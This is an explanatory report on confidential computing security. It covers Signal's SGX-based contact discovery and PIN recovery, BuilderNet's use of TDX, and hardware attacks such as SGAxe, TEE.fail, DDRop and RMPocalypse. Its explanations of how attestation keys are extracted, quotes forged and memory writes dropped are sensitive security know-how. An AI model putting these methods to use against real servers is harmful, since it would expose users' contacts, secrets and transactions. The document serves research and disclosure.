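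Cloud companies can vouch for their own machines without witnesses. Google now has a public registry where a verifier can look up a machine's identifier to check whether Google owns the machine. Flashbots, which develops software for building Ethereum blocks, has added this check to its verification library. Intel has designed a more general method, Platform Ownership Endorsement, that would let any hosting company sign a statement that it controls a given machine. The Ritual engineer expected it to help especially smaller hosts, which had no endorsement of their own, but Intel had not yet released the necessary tools.

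*Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) argues that users of confidential computing were already trusting data centers implicitly, and that this trust should be explicit and verifiable. This is the best argument for these schemes. None of them changes the memory encryption, but they let a user learn whose machine it is, which an ordinary quote doesn't reveal. A user who knows that a machine belongs to Google can at least judge Google's security and its reasons to behave well.

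The Ritual engineer found that every network that published a response either already controlled who could join or gave up open membership, and none said that a valid quote would be enough from then on. One reader asked whether this meant that TEEs don't work and everyone should "just trust GCE/Azure/AWS". The engineer replied that a cloud company's endorsement addresses the specific danger of an attacker possessing the machine, but conceded that it does not protect against a government with authority over the company.

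The benefit of approved hosts also depends on what a network uses them for. The engineer points out that if several hosts run the same computation, one honest host can expose a false result, so adding hosts improves integrity. Crust could in principle have independent machines check whether a file exists. On Secret, every node holds the seed, so adding approved hosts still increases the risk that it leaks.

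## Signal's contact discovery and PIN recovery

Signal, the nonprofit behind the encrypted messaging app, uses SGX to keep its users' information from itself. One kind of enclave works out which of a user's contacts are on Signal, and another stores a secret that lets people recover their data with a short PIN. Neither handles messages, which users' phones encrypt before sending. Signal decides which machines join its service, so a stranger can't register a server with a forged quote, as one could on Secret Network.

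### Comparing address books

A new Signal user wants to know which of their contacts already use the app. If the app uploaded the user's address book for the server to compare with the list of registered numbers, the operator would learn whom each user knows. Signal's app used to send a shortened hash of each number instead. This gave little protection, because there are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and an ordinary graphics card can hash them all within minutes and find the number behind each hash.

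Signal's published server code did not keep the hashes, but Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, explained in *Technology preview* (2017) that users could not check whether the servers were running that code. Signal could have secretly changed it to record every request, on its own or under a government order, and so could a hacker. Signal had looked at purely cryptographic methods such as private set intersection, in which two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest, and had concluded that none would work for it.

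SGX was designed with copy protection in mind. PowerDVD's enclave, for example, ran on the customer's PC and protected the film studio from the customer. Signal reversed this arrangement by running the enclave on its own server and having the user's phone check the quote. If the measurement in the quote matches the published code, the phone sends the address book through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave. The enclave looks up the numbers and returns the matches. Anyone can compile Signal's source code and confirm that it produces the expected measurement.

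### Hiding which numbers the enclave looks up

Whoever controls the server can see which addresses the enclave uses, even though the enclave's memory is encrypted. The operating system can make every memory access fail, which reveals which 4-kilobyte page was being accessed. Someone with a probe on the memory bus can narrow the location down to a single cache line.

If the enclave kept the registered numbers in a hash table, it would store each number at a memory address calculated from the number itself, and it would check a contact by reading the address calculated from that contact's number. The enclave has to get the list of registered users from the untrusted server, so the operator could watch it fill the table and note where each number went. The operator could also submit known numbers and see which addresses the enclave read. After that, the addresses read during a query would reveal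 the user's contacts.

The enclave could avoid this by comparing each contact with every registered number in turn, since the pattern of accesses would always be the same, but with a billion users this would take far too long. Signal's enclave instead puts the contacts from many users' requests into one small hash table, then goes through the registered numbers once, always in the same order, and checks each of them against the table. This single pass serves all the requests in the batch.

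Filling the small table could also leak information. If a batch had two contacts that belonged in lines 3 and 7, an ordinary program would write only to those lines. An observer who saw those writes could then watch the enclave check registered numbers against the table. A number checked against line 3 or 7 might be one of the contacts, and the observer could rule out any number checked against an empty line.

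Signal's enclave goes through every line of the table and writes every contact to it, using a real slot if the contact belongs in that line and a dummy slot if it doesn't. Every line therefore receives the same number of writes. Even someone probing the memory bus can't tell which slot within a line has changed, so all the lines look alike.

The remaining steps follow the same principle. The enclave compares each registered number with every contact in the relevant line, and writes to a results line whether or not it finds a match. Critical parts of the code contain no branches, because the branch the processor takes can also be visible in its memory accesses.

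Marlinspike acknowledged a small leak. Each line has room for 12 contacts, so if 13 registered numbers belong in the same line, an observer knows that the batch can't contain all of them. He also said that the method would protect against someone who attached hardware to the memory bus. That was reasonable for the pattern of accesses, but it did not cover the theft of Intel's attestation key, which researchers have since stolen by attaching hardware to the bus.

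### The change to oblivious RAM

*EnigMap*, by Tinoco, Gao and Shi, reports that the 2017 system used 500 servers for the scan and that its 2022 replacement needed six. Signal described the new lookup in *Technology Deep Dive*, an August 2022 blog post by gconnell. The lookup uses oblivious RAM, the technique that SCRT Labs had found too difficult to adopt for Secret Network.

Signal's version is based on Path ORAM, which arranges the entries in a binary tree and assigns each one to a random leaf. An entry can be anywhere on the path from the root to its leaf. To look it up, the enclave reads the whole path, assigns the entry to a new random leaf, and writes the path back. The next lookup of that entry reads another random path, so an observer can't tell whether two lookups were for the same number.

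According to Tinoco and colleagues, the computation needed for a lookup is proportional to (log *n*)², where *n* is the number of registered users. With a billion users, log₂ *n* is about 30, and its square is about 900. The older scan took a billion steps for each batch of lookups. Leaving aside constant factors, a batch would have to contain more than a million lookups for the scan to take fewer steps per lookup.

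In 2017 Marlinspike had considered Path ORAM but rejected it as a poor fit for a huge number of tiny entries. The much larger enclaves on later servers probably helped make the new design practical. But those enclaves lack the counter tree, so Signal's faster lookup runs on hardware with weaker protection against someone with physical access to the server.

Neither design prevents outsiders from using contact discovery to find out who has an account. Hagen, Weinert and colleagues (2020), in *All the Numbers are US*, checked every US mobile phone number against Signal using very few resources. They sent ordinary queries, which the service answered correctly. The enclave hides the user's address book, but it has to reveal whether a number is registered. A service can limit how many numbers each account may check, but it can't remove this leak without making contact discovery useless.

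### A secret behind a short PIN

Signal relied on the phone's address book, so it didn't have to store anyone's contacts. This also made usernames hard to introduce, because the address book has no place for them and a user who lost the phone would lose any contacts known only by username. Signal wanted to keep an encrypted copy of these contacts on its servers, but the user would then need a key that survived the loss of the phone.

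*Technology Preview for secure value recovery* (jlund, 2019) introduced a system that combines the user's PIN with a long random secret stored in an enclave, so the user has to remember only the PIN. A four-digit PIN is too weak on its own because it has only 10,000 possible values. A random 12-word passphrase would be strong enough, but few people would remember one.

| Value | How the app gets it | Where it is kept |
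|---|---|---|
| Stretched key | Argon2(PIN) | Nowhere: the app recomputes it from the PIN |
| Authentication key | HMAC(stretched key, "Auth Key") | In the enclave |
| c1 | HMAC(stretched key, "Master Key Encryption") | Nowhere: the app recomputes it from the PIN |
| c2 | 256 random bits | In the enclave |
| Master key | HMAC(c1, c2) | On the user's phone |

Argon2 is deliberately slow, so each guess at the PIN takes longer. HMAC is a standard way to derive one key from another. On a new phone, the user enters the PIN, and the app computes the authentication key and sends it to the enclave. If the key is correct, the enclave returns c2, and the app can rebuild the master key that protects the user's data.

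The enclave also counts wrong guesses. If it locks the account after five, an attacker has one chance in 2,000 of guessing a random four-digit PIN. The attacker's odds are better in practice because many people choose predictable PINs.

If the enclave saved its count of PIN guesses to disk, a malicious operator could roll the count back and start guessing again. Signal therefore kept the count and the secrets only in the enclave's memory. A power failure would erase them, so several enclaves in different data centers had to hold copies. But if each copy kept its own count, an operator could start 1,000 copies, cut them off from one another, and get ten guesses from each, enough to try every four-digit PIN.

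Signal solved this with Raft, a protocol in which a majority of a group of servers must agree on each change before it takes effect. An enclave cut off from the others can't get a majority, so it can't allow extra PIN guesses. The enclaves check each other's quotes before sharing any data, as the nodes on Secret Network do.

To protect against side channels, Signal also inserted a barrier before every conditional branch in the enclave's code. The barriers stop the processor from executing instructions early based on a prediction of which branch the program will take. Compiler developers had called the slowdown from this method catastrophic for general use, but a recovery service does not need to be fast. jlund added that if Signal fell behind on Intel's patches, its users' attestation checks would begin to fail.

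### SGAxe and the fake replica

In June 2020, about six months after that announcement, researchers published SGAxe, an attack that extracted attestation keys from fully patched processors. Its first author, Stephan van Schaik, later led the SGX.Fail study. *CacheOut and SGAxe*, a talk on the attack by van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues, used Signal's recovery system as its example.

SGAxe relied on CacheOut, the same team's attack on Intel's earlier repairs. Intel processors move data through small internal buffers, and attacks published in 2019 read data left behind in them. Intel's fix overwrote the buffers whenever the processor switched from one program to another. In CacheOut, the attacker waits for this overwrite, then fills part of the cache with their own data. This pushes the victim's data out of the cache and into one of the newly overwritten buffers, where the attacker can read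 it. By choosing which part of the cache to fill, the attacker can influence which data is pushed out, even long after the victim last used it.

Signal's barriers did not stop this leak, and the attack did not have to involve Signal's own machines. The researchers took an attestation key from Intel's Quoting Enclave on a test machine that Intel considered trustworthy, and could then sign quotes that Intel's Attestation Service accepted. They demonstrated this with a Twitter account that produced a signed quote for anyone who messaged it, and it signed more than 100 within two hours. They set the developer identity in these quotes to a fixed value so that nobody could use them to impersonate a real service.

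A forged quote was particularly dangerous for PIN recovery because the enclaves give all their data to any new replica that passes attestation. An attacker could present an ordinary program as a replica running in SGX, and the program would receive every user's c2 and authentication key in readable form. The attacker could then test PINs on their own computer, where the guess limit would not apply.

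An attacker with the same kind of key could also collect address books by running an impostor server. The server would send phones a forged quote with the measurement they expected, and the phones would reply with their users' contacts. It would get only the contacts submitted while it was running, whereas a fake replica of the recovery service would immediately receive everything that service had stored.

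An outsider with only a stolen key could do neither, because the attack also requires getting into Signal's internal network or making phones connect to the wrong server. Van Schaik and colleagues said nobody could carry out the attack on Signal from home, and listed a subpoena, an insider and hacked machines as possible routes.

Intel released a patch and carried out a TCB recovery, but its attestation service kept accepting the researchers' key for a month after they published. Signal's assurance that outdated machines would fail attestation therefore became true only after that delay, and until then a forger could still pass. On their website, *CacheOut*, the researchers reported no known malicious use but warned that neither attack leaves traces in ordinary log files.

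### Green's objection

In July 2020 Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, criticized the recovery system on his blog, Cryptography Engineering. He mainly argued that cryptography alone protects only users with strong passwords, and that everyone else depends on SGX to hide the random secret and limit guesses. If SGX fails, an attacker could try all 10,000 four-digit PINs in under three hours, even if Argon2 took a full second per guess.

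Green also doubted that SGX would stay secure. Researchers had by then extracted attestation keys twice, first with Foreshadow and then with SGAxe. He wrote that at any time in the previous two years he could have talked to an academic who knew of a catastrophic, unpatched SGX flaw. Intelligence agencies have more resources than university groups and don't publish what they find.

Green did not object to people choosing the service. But Signal had nagged users to create a PIN without clearly explaining that this would upload their contacts, and eventually blocked them from using the app until they created one. He picked the simplest PIN the app would accept and suspected that others had reused their phone's passcode. By then, Signal was testing an option to disable the PIN. Users could also choose a long passphrase, which would protect them even if SGX failed.

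The system protected contact lists, so Signal could argue that even a broken enclave would leave its users no worse off than users of competing apps, which stored those lists unencrypted. Green expected Signal to use the system for more sensitive data too, probably including message backups. A later version's designers said in 2024 that it was meant to solve the problem of lost message history.

### Splitting the secret among three vendors

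Signal had hoped from the beginning to spread the secrets across different kinds of hardware and different organizations. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System*, a 2024 paper, reports that Secure Value Recovery 3 (SVR3) does this and is the first deployed system of its kind. SVR3 divides its trust among Intel's SGX in Microsoft's cloud, AMD's SEV-SNP in Google's cloud, and Amazon's Nitro enclaves in Amazon's own cloud.

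It is easy to split a random secret into three shares so that any two reveal nothing about it, but the PIN is harder to protect. If every enclave stored the same authentication key, an attacker who broke into the weakest enclave could use its key to test all 10,000 four-digit PINs offline. The attacker would then only need to present the correct PIN to the other enclaves to obtain their shares.

In 2019 jlund proposed solving this with an oblivious pseudorandom function, which lets a server apply its secret key to a user's PIN without seeing the PIN or the result. In a common version, the app converts the PIN into a point *P* on an elliptic curve, multiplies it by a random number *r*, and sends the server *rP*, which looks random. The server multiplies this by its own secret *k* and returns *krP*. The app then removes *r* to get *kP*. It does this with every server and combines the results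 into the authentication key, so nobody can test a guess without help from every server, and each server can refuse after too many attempts.

An attacker therefore has to break all three technologies, and do so within the same period, because the system changes its keys from time to time, which makes any share stolen earlier useless. The designers reason that vendors patch many flaws quickly, so an attacker will rarely have a working attack on all three at once.

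The three technologies are not completely independent. Battering RAM worked against both SGX and SEV-SNP. But an attacker would still need physical access to servers in both Microsoft's and Google's data centers, and a way to break Amazon's enclaves. The companies are all American, so one government could in principle pressure all three, but it would have to make them attack their own customers' machines, a much greater demand than asking for a file.

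Contact discovery can't easily use the same method and still runs in SGX alone. One share of a random secret reveals nothing to the enclave that stores it, but an enclave has to read phone numbers to look them up.

### Two race conditions in Signal's code

In 2026 researchers at V12 reported two vulnerabilities in the contact discovery enclave. Both were in code Signal had written, and Intel's processors worked as designed. According to CyberInsider, V12 researcher Nihal developed working exploits and tested them on SGX hardware matching the Azure machines Signal uses in production.

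Both were race conditions, bugs that appear only when two operations happen in a particular order. On an ordinary server, the window for such a bug may last less than a microsecond and almost never cause trouble. But an SGX enclave depends on an untrusted operating system to start and schedule its threads, so a malicious operator can pause one thread during that window, let another run for as long as necessary, and then resume the first.

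One bug concerned the database of registered users, which the enclave divides into shards. Each shard was supposed to have a single worker thread, but the enclave did not stop the host from starting a second. With two workers on the same shard, the host could make the enclave write to memory that it had already freed and reused. V12 turned this bug into a way to read any part of the enclave's memory.

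The other bug was more serious. When a user connects, the enclave creates an object in memory to represent the client. Before using the object, the enclave checked that it was valid and then, in a separate step, marked it as in use. A hostile host could pause the enclave between these steps, free the object, and fill the same memory with its own data. The enclave would then treat that data as the object it had checked. It used some of the data as function pointers, which tell the program what code to run next, so V12 gained control of the processor's registers and could run code inside the enclave.

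V12 used each bug to extract the 32-byte private key that the enclave uses in the Noise protocol to set up encrypted channels with users' phones. With the key, the operator could pose as the enclave and decrypt the queries that phones sent. An operator who could run code in the enclave or read its memory could presumably also have copied address books as the enclave processed them.

The exploits required control of the host, so an outsider could not have used them, and the enclave never held the keys to users' messages. An attacker could have gained, at most, information about whom people knew. The enclave's only purpose was to protect that information, and exposing it can still endanger a journalist's source.

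Signal fixed the worker bug by having the enclave enforce the limit of one worker per shard. It fixed the client-object bug by combining the check and the marking into a single atomic operation, which the host can't interrupt halfway. Unlike Intel's responses to the memory-bus attacks, these fixes are complete, and Signal could make them without waiting for Intel, a motherboard maker or new hardware.

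CyberInsider told users that they did not need to do anything, because Signal had applied the fixes on its servers. This advice is fine for anyone who trusts Signal. However, only a hostile operator could have exploited the bugs, and such an operator could have kept running the old enclave. Users are safe from such an operator only once their version of the app rejects the old enclave's measurement.

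Other enclave software has had such bugs too. In *TeeRex*, Cloosters, Rodler and Davi (2020) built a tool to look for memory errors in compiled enclaves and concluded that developers easily introduce exploitable ones. Even careful developers can inherit flaws from their tools. Another study, *A Tale of Two Worlds*, led to security patches in the enclave development kits of Intel, Microsoft and Google, and in the compiler for Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors.

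Signal's openness helped here because anyone could read the contact discovery code and look for mistakes, which is much harder with Qualcomm's closed TEE software or Intel's chips. Computer-checked proofs could go further. Google DeepMind announced in November 2026 that it had used AI agents to prove properties of Signal's encryption library (*Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats and a US grand jury subpoena*, 2026). The proofs cover one-to-one chats but not the servers. A similar proof for the enclave would have to account for an operating system that schedules threads in the most harmful order it can, because V12's exploits depended on such scheduling.

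### Whether users have to trust Signal anyway

Jarkko Sakkinen, a Linux kernel developer, thinks Signal's use of SGX does nothing for users who distrust Signal. In his view, it only helps Signal protect contact discovery from third parties, and users have to believe that Signal is honest. He thinks it is, but points out that a dishonest operator could imitate SGX in software. He would be more convinced if the app verified a certificate chain back to Intel.

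Sakkinen's claim goes too far as a description of the design. Signal's accounts say that the phone performs remote attestation before it sends anything, and an imitation enclave without an Intel attestation key would fail that check. But researchers have repeatedly extracted such keys, and an operator who had one could do what Sakkinen describes. Signal also writes the app that performs the check, so it could release a version that skips it, though someone might notice the change.

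The enclave still makes betrayal much harder. Without it, one employee could add a line to the server code to record every address book, and nobody outside Signal could tell. Because the code runs in an enclave, that change would alter the measurement, and phones would refuse to connect. To get around this, the employee would need an unpatched flaw in the processor or the enclave's code, a stolen attestation key, or access to a server in one of Microsoft's data centers. All of these are possible, as the record shows, but they take skill and time and would probably involve more people who might object.

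The same applies to a government that wants Signal's help. In October 2026 a US grand jury subpoenaed Signal about four phone numbers. Only one had an account, and Signal handed over the time the account was created and the date it last connected, according to *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats and a US grand jury subpoena*. This is good evidence that Signal keeps very little, but weaker evidence that the enclave protects users, because a subpoena covers existing records and Signal did not keep address books even before it adopted SGX. The enclave would matter more if a court ordered Signal to start recording contacts. Signal could then truthfully say that changing the server code wouldn't be enough, though a determined government might order it to present a forged attestation quote instead.

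Signal has found another way to reduce how much users must trust it to provide the right encryption keys. A malicious server could give a user the wrong key for a contact and intercept their messages. Since August 2026 the app has been able to check keys automatically against a ledger that the companies Cloudflare and Trail of Bits audit, according to SC Media's *Signal introduces automatic key verification to combat man-in-the-middle attacks* (2026). The auditors can expose a false key because the server has to record it in the ledger. A server that copied a user's address book would leave no such entry, so this approach would not work for contact discovery.

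Signal does not appear to have published a plan for moving off SGX before Intel's support ends. Contact discovery should be easier to move than PIN recovery. Its enclave stores no address books and gets the list of registered numbers from the server, so Signal can start a new enclave on different hardware and update the app to accept its measurement. Moving PIN recovery needs more care where secrets exist only in the memory of SGX enclaves. Signal could write code to transfer those secrets to the new hardware, or have each user's app upload a fresh one, but the second method would not help anyone who lost their phone before the change and tried to recover their data afterwards.

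## Confidential virtual machines and GPU attestation: BuilderNet, TEE.fail and DDRop

Intel's move from SGX to TDX has made trusted hardware easier to use but not much harder to break. In October 2025 researchers announced that they had extracted a signing key from a fully patched TDX server, and in September 2026 another team got a TDX server to sign a false measurement with the server's own key. Both teams needed physical access to the machine, which Intel and AMD say their products do not defend against.

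### What BuilderNet's users rely on

On the Ethereum blockchain, specialists called block builders decide which pending transactions go into the next block and in what order. A builder who sees a large purchase coming can frontrun it, buying first and selling afterwards at the higher price. Traders can keep their transactions out of public view by sending them privately to a builder, but they then have to trust that builder. Builders can also profit legitimately from ordering transactions well, and apps that supply many transactions make private deals with builders to recover some of that profit.

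Flashbots' BuilderNet offers an alternative to these deals. At its launch, BuilderNet promised to compensate all users under an open-source refund rule. The software calculates a transaction's contribution by comparing the best blocks it could build with and without that transaction, according to *Questions about BuilderNet Block‑Building, Refund Rule, and TEE Guarantees*, a discussion on Flashbots' forum. If the best block earns 1.00 ether with the transaction and 0.97 without it, the transaction contributed 0.03 ether.

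Several operators run BuilderNet nodes, and any of them could profit from cheating, so all the nodes run in TDX. Anyone can compile the nodes' virtual machine image and compare the result with the measurements BuilderNet publishes. Each node creates a certificate for encrypted connections and keeps the private key inside the virtual machine. BuilderNet's *Verifiable system integrity* explains that the people who supply transactions can use remote attestation to confirm that an operator runs the correct software.

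Users therefore rely on the quote as evidence that the operator can't read pending transactions and that the node won't frontrun them or cheat on refunds. An operator who could forge a quote could do all three, and the users would see nothing unusual.

### TEE.fail and the key above the attestation key

The TEE.fail attack became public on October 28, 2025. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe equipment for watching a server's memory that they built for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. They note that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The attack was the first of its kind on DDR5, the memory that current servers use.

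TDX and SGX require at least eight memory modules, which give a server 16 memory channels, and the researchers' equipment could monitor only one of them. But an operator controls the machine's kernel, which decides where data goes in memory. The researchers worked out which addresses used the monitored channel and had the kernel put the data they wanted to record there. They also controlled when the enclave ran, so they knew what it was doing when they recorded the traffic.

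TDX still depended on SGX for attestation. Both rely on the Provisioning Certification Enclave, an Intel enclave that uses a machine's certification key to sign that machine's attestation keys. Memory encryption was deterministic, as on the older servers, which let TEE.fail recover the certification key from repeated ciphertexts. This key is one level above the quote-signing key that WireTap had extracted. With it, the researchers could create their own attestation keys and certify them as if they came from a genuine Quoting Enclave.

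They could then sign any SGX or TDX quote on any computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the attack took about 15 minutes and that the researchers forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, which passed verification with the status UpToDate. This result matters to anyone who moved to TDX to escape SGX's problems. It also means Intel will presumably have to find another way to sign TDX quotes on processors that no longer have SGX.

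Chuang and colleagues tried the forged quotes on a BuilderNet instance in a laboratory. They showed that a malicious operator could extract the node's configuration secrets and frontrun its users without detection. They did not attack the live network, which handles millions of dollars a month.

A forged quote also passed the verification software of Automata, a company whose code lets blockchains check quotes. The researchers used a test network, but the Ritual engineer found Automata's verifier on 11 live blockchains. Some projects that use it also check a machine's network address or keep their own list of permitted enclaves, but those that accept any machine with a valid quote would not catch a forgery.

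Without using the stolen certification key, the researchers used their equipment to extract the private key from a Secret Network node's enclave, then used that private key to get the network's master key. They did this to show that hardening the enclaves Intel uses for attestation, which Secret had been looking for ways to do, would not have prevented the theft.

The team attacked AMD servers that used ciphertext hiding, the company's newest protection. Ciphertext hiding stops a malicious hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory, but not someone who reads the same data from the wires. The researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, while it ran inside an AMD confidential virtual machine. They did not obtain the key that AMD's processor uses to sign attestation reports.

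### A GPU report from another computer

Nvidia's attestation relies on the CPU's, because the GPU's report does not show which program is using the GPU. The customer has to trust the software in the confidential virtual machine to obtain a report from the attached GPU and to send data only to that GPU.

If the CPU's quote is false, the customer cannot tell what software is handling the GPU's report. Chuang and colleagues took a report from a GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own, without extracting an Nvidia key. Both the report and the GPU that signed it were genuine, but that GPU was not doing the customer's work. A random challenge from the customer would not necessarily expose this, because an attacker with access to a protected GPU elsewhere can forward the challenge to it.

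The researchers demonstrated this on dstack, Phala's software for running packaged applications in TDX, using one application that hosts programming notebooks and another that provides a chat interface to a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any TEE protection, so the operator could have read users' data or changed the results.

Nvidia can't fix this by revoking the GPU's key, since nobody has stolen it. A GPU report that identified the host machine would make borrowing harder, because the customer could notice that the two reports came from different machines. But an attacker who had stolen the host's certification key could still lie about the software running there, so the fix has to come mainly from the CPU vendors.

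### Memory that is out of date

The TEE.fail attack only observed memory traffic. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer that interferes with it. The parts cost $159 per interposer in a batch of ten, not counting assembly or design research. The circuit is small, takes minutes to install and runs at the full speed of DDR5. TEE.fail's equipment had to slow the memory down, which an alert user might have noticed.

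Battering RAM rerouted addresses on DDR4, but DDR5's command format makes this impractical. DDRop uses the memory's error handling instead. A DDR5 module checks each command for transmission errors, ignores any command that has one, and alerts the processor. The interposer introduces an error into a write command and then blocks the alert. The module discards the write, and the processor continues as if the write had succeeded.

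When the interposer drops a write, the old contents stay in place, correctly encrypted. A program that reduces an account balance from 100 to 20 can then later read 100 again. The memory lacks freshness, a guarantee that a value read from an address is the latest one written there. Early SGX chips had this guarantee, but current SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP do not.

*New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports the researchers' claim that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. DDRop changes the contents of protected memory, whereas the earlier TEE.fail attack read a secret from such a system and used it to forge attestation quotes.

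### A genuine signature on a false measurement

To forge a measurement with DDRop, the attacker starts their own virtual machine on the server, containing any back door they like. TDX's trusted firmware, the TDX module, records the virtual machine's launch measurement in a protected control structure. At this point the measurement is correct, so a customer who saw it would refuse to send any secrets.

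The attacker next targets the virtual machine's page tables, which determine the physical memory the machine can reach. The TDX module encrypts these tables and keeps them out of the hypervisor's control. When the host supplies memory for a new table, the module first fills it with empty entries. DDRop drops those writes, so the memory still holds encrypted data that the attacker left there earlier. The processor then decrypts that data into page-table entries of the attacker's choice.

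The virtual machine can now access any physical address, including its own control structure, where it replaces its launch measurement with that of the program the customer expects. When it requests an attestation report, the TDX module reads the false measurement and issues a valid report. The server's genuine keys are then used to sign a quote that looks correct to the customer.

The attacker in DDRop never learns a secret key. DDRop is therefore less convenient than TEE.fail for forging many quotes, but it also leaves less for Intel to find and revoke.

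| | TEE.fail | DDRop |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of parts | Under $1,000 | $159 |
| Action on the memory bus | Records slowed traffic | Drops writes at full speed |
| Source of the false TDX quote | Attacker signs it using a stolen key | Server signs a measurement that the attacker changed |
| Where the attacker can produce it | Any computer | A server with the interposer installed |
| Demonstrated on AMD SEV-SNP | Theft of signing keys from software in a virtual machine | Interference with protected virtual machines |

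The difference affects networks that accept only machines on an approved list. A TEE.fail attacker who steals a key from an approved machine can keep using the key elsewhere after removing the equipment. A DDRop attacker has to tamper with an approved machine and run the false program there, so an inspection during the attack could in principle find the interposer.

De Meulemeester and colleagues also attacked other customers' virtual machines. TDX has a debug setting that lets the host read a virtual machine's memory, and customers leave it off in production. The researchers overwrote the part of the victim's control structure that contains this setting. Without the victim's encryption key, they could only write data that decrypted to random noise, which had a 50% chance of turning the setting on. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes five has about a 97% chance of success.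 The host then copies the victim's memory through the ordinary debug interface and restores the original encrypted data. The victim keeps running, and its attestation status doesn't change.

The attacker can read other customers' memory or switch on their debug setting this way only in TDX's default mode, logical integrity. In the optional cryptographic integrity mode, the processor detects when someone has altered a virtual machine's memory using a different key. But the forged measurement works in both modes, because the attacker's virtual machine changes its own control structure. That structure has the same key as the rest of the machine's memory, so the check doesn't detect the change.

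Cryptographic integrity therefore protects a virtual machine that is already running, but it doesn't prevent a customer from sending their data to an impostor.

DDRop reports weaker results against AMD than against Intel. It describes interfering with protected virtual machines on AMD servers, but reports forged attestation only for Intel's TDX. However, AMD's attestation is not safe from all interposers, since Battering RAM had already falsified it on servers with DDR4 memory (Keysight, 2025).

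### What the vendors and BuilderNet answered

After TEE.fail, Intel and AMD continued to exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Intel listed its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected.

The TEE.fail researchers had built a bot that made fake quotes with a genuine key, and Intel updated its revocation lists so that verifiers would reject them. Intel warned that the sample verification tool supplied with the bot contained an old list and would still accept the quotes. Any other verifier that doesn't fetch the new list will also accept them. Intel could act against these forgeries because the researchers had made them public, which a criminal would have no reason to do.

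When Battering RAM appeared, Intel suggested that customers could get additional protection from Total Memory Encryption – Multi-Key, a feature of some Xeon processors, SecurityWeek reported. TDX builds on this feature, so DDRop shows the limits of that protection. The feature's stronger integrity mode blocks some of DDRop's attacks but does not prevent the forged measurement.

Flashbots said that neither TEE.fail nor the two earlier attacks applied to BuilderNet and that it did not need to change anything. The researchers had attacked a laboratory instance, whereas the real network admits only approved operators, who must use approved cloud companies. The TEE.fail paper also mentions forging attestations from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Flashbots replied that a forged attestation would not be enough to join the network, because BuilderNet also checks each node's network address against a list.

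This defends well against an outsider with a stolen key. But the protection would come from the network address list, which works because Flashbots knows its operators. Flashbots eventually wants to open BuilderNet to anyone, which would remove much of this protection. It plans to require proof that each machine is in an approved data center.

### Whether vendors can exclude physical access

Schneier describes a TEE as a way to separate the company that runs a chip from the vendor that secures it and the customer whose data it processes. If the company that runs the chip can defeat the TEE with $159 of parts, the customer still has to trust that company. An Ars Technica article, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), quotes the security specialist HD Moore, who was surprised that Intel and AMD would exclude physical access "when it's the entire point".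 The article also reports that more than a dozen organizations gave confusing, misleading or false assurances about TEEs.

De Meulemeester and colleagues argue against the exclusion on practical grounds. Their attacker needs one short visit to the server and can do everything else in software. A technician or contractor with access to the racks could make that visit, and someone in the supply chain could tamper with the memory before delivery. The authorities could also order a company to give them access.

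The Ritual engineer is more sympathetic to the vendors. Google's data centers have armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance and six layers of physical controls. An attacker would have to get the equipment past all of these, fit it to the right server and retrieve the results, and several people would probably notice. The engineer considers it reasonable for most customers to rely on this physical security.

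A government would probably choose a quieter method anyway. The engineer mentions US national security letters, which demand records and can forbid the recipient to tell anyone, and says the government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. The engineer speculates that such letters could force Intel or AMD to hand over a chip's root keys while the cloud company gave the government access to the machine. That seems to go beyond the customer and transaction records these letters normally cover, but a government might find another legal basis. If it did, better memory encryption would not help, because the government would have the keys.

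The Ritual engineer quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, as saying that the technology's purpose is to make compelled disclosure of customers' data "technically too expensive". She rejects the idea that it can make the host harmless. Her claim is more modest than what vendors tend to advertise, and it fits the evidence better. An operator who has to order an employee to attach an interposer takes a much greater risk than one who can copy a file.

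Intel and AMD are entitled to say what their products can't do, but customers can reasonably accept those limits only if they know about them.

How much the limit matters also depends on whether the person who might cheat has physical access to the machine. BuilderNet's operators rent virtual machines from cloud companies, so an operator who wants to frontrun users can't get to the server. The cloud company can, but it has little reason to risk its business for such trades. Attestation therefore gives users useful protection even though it can't withstand an interposer. It would protect them much less if operators kept the servers in their own buildings.

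Flashbots also supports the Trustless TEE Initiative, which aims to develop chips that remain secure even when an attacker has physical access to them. One proposed design regenerates its signing key from tiny physical variations in the silicon instead of storing it, and probing the chip tends to destroy those variations. The Ritual engineer describes this as a four-year research program and expects a complete processor of this kind to take longer.

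### Attacks that need only software

AMD's confidential virtual machines have a poor record of keeping out malicious software, which makes it harder to accept the exclusion of physical attacks. AMD's SEV-SNP depends on a table that records the owner of each page of memory, and several attacks have targeted the server's initial setup of this table.

*RMPocalypse*, published in October 2025, found that an attacker could write to the table during its initialization, and that a single write disabled the protection for the whole machine. The attacker could then turn on debug mode in customers' virtual machines or bypass attestation, and the method worked every time.

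The Fabricked attack of 2026 left the table unprotected by tampering with the chip's internal memory routing. *Mior* (2026), from the same research project, describes a second way to do this. AMD's secure processor, a small separate core that sets up the protection, normally writes the table to memory and checks the result. In Mior, a malicious host redirects those reads and writes to a device it controls. The secure processor's checks succeed, but the real memory has no working protection. The host can then read and change a virtual machine's memory and forge valid attestation reports.

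Two other attacks concern the processor core. *StackWarp* worked on fully patched AMD Zen 5 processors when hyper-threading was on. It let a malicious host alter the stack pointer of a virtual machine running on the other thread of the same core. The stack pointer marks where a program keeps its temporary data and the address it should return to. By altering it, the researchers recovered a private key, logged in without the right password and gained administrator rights.

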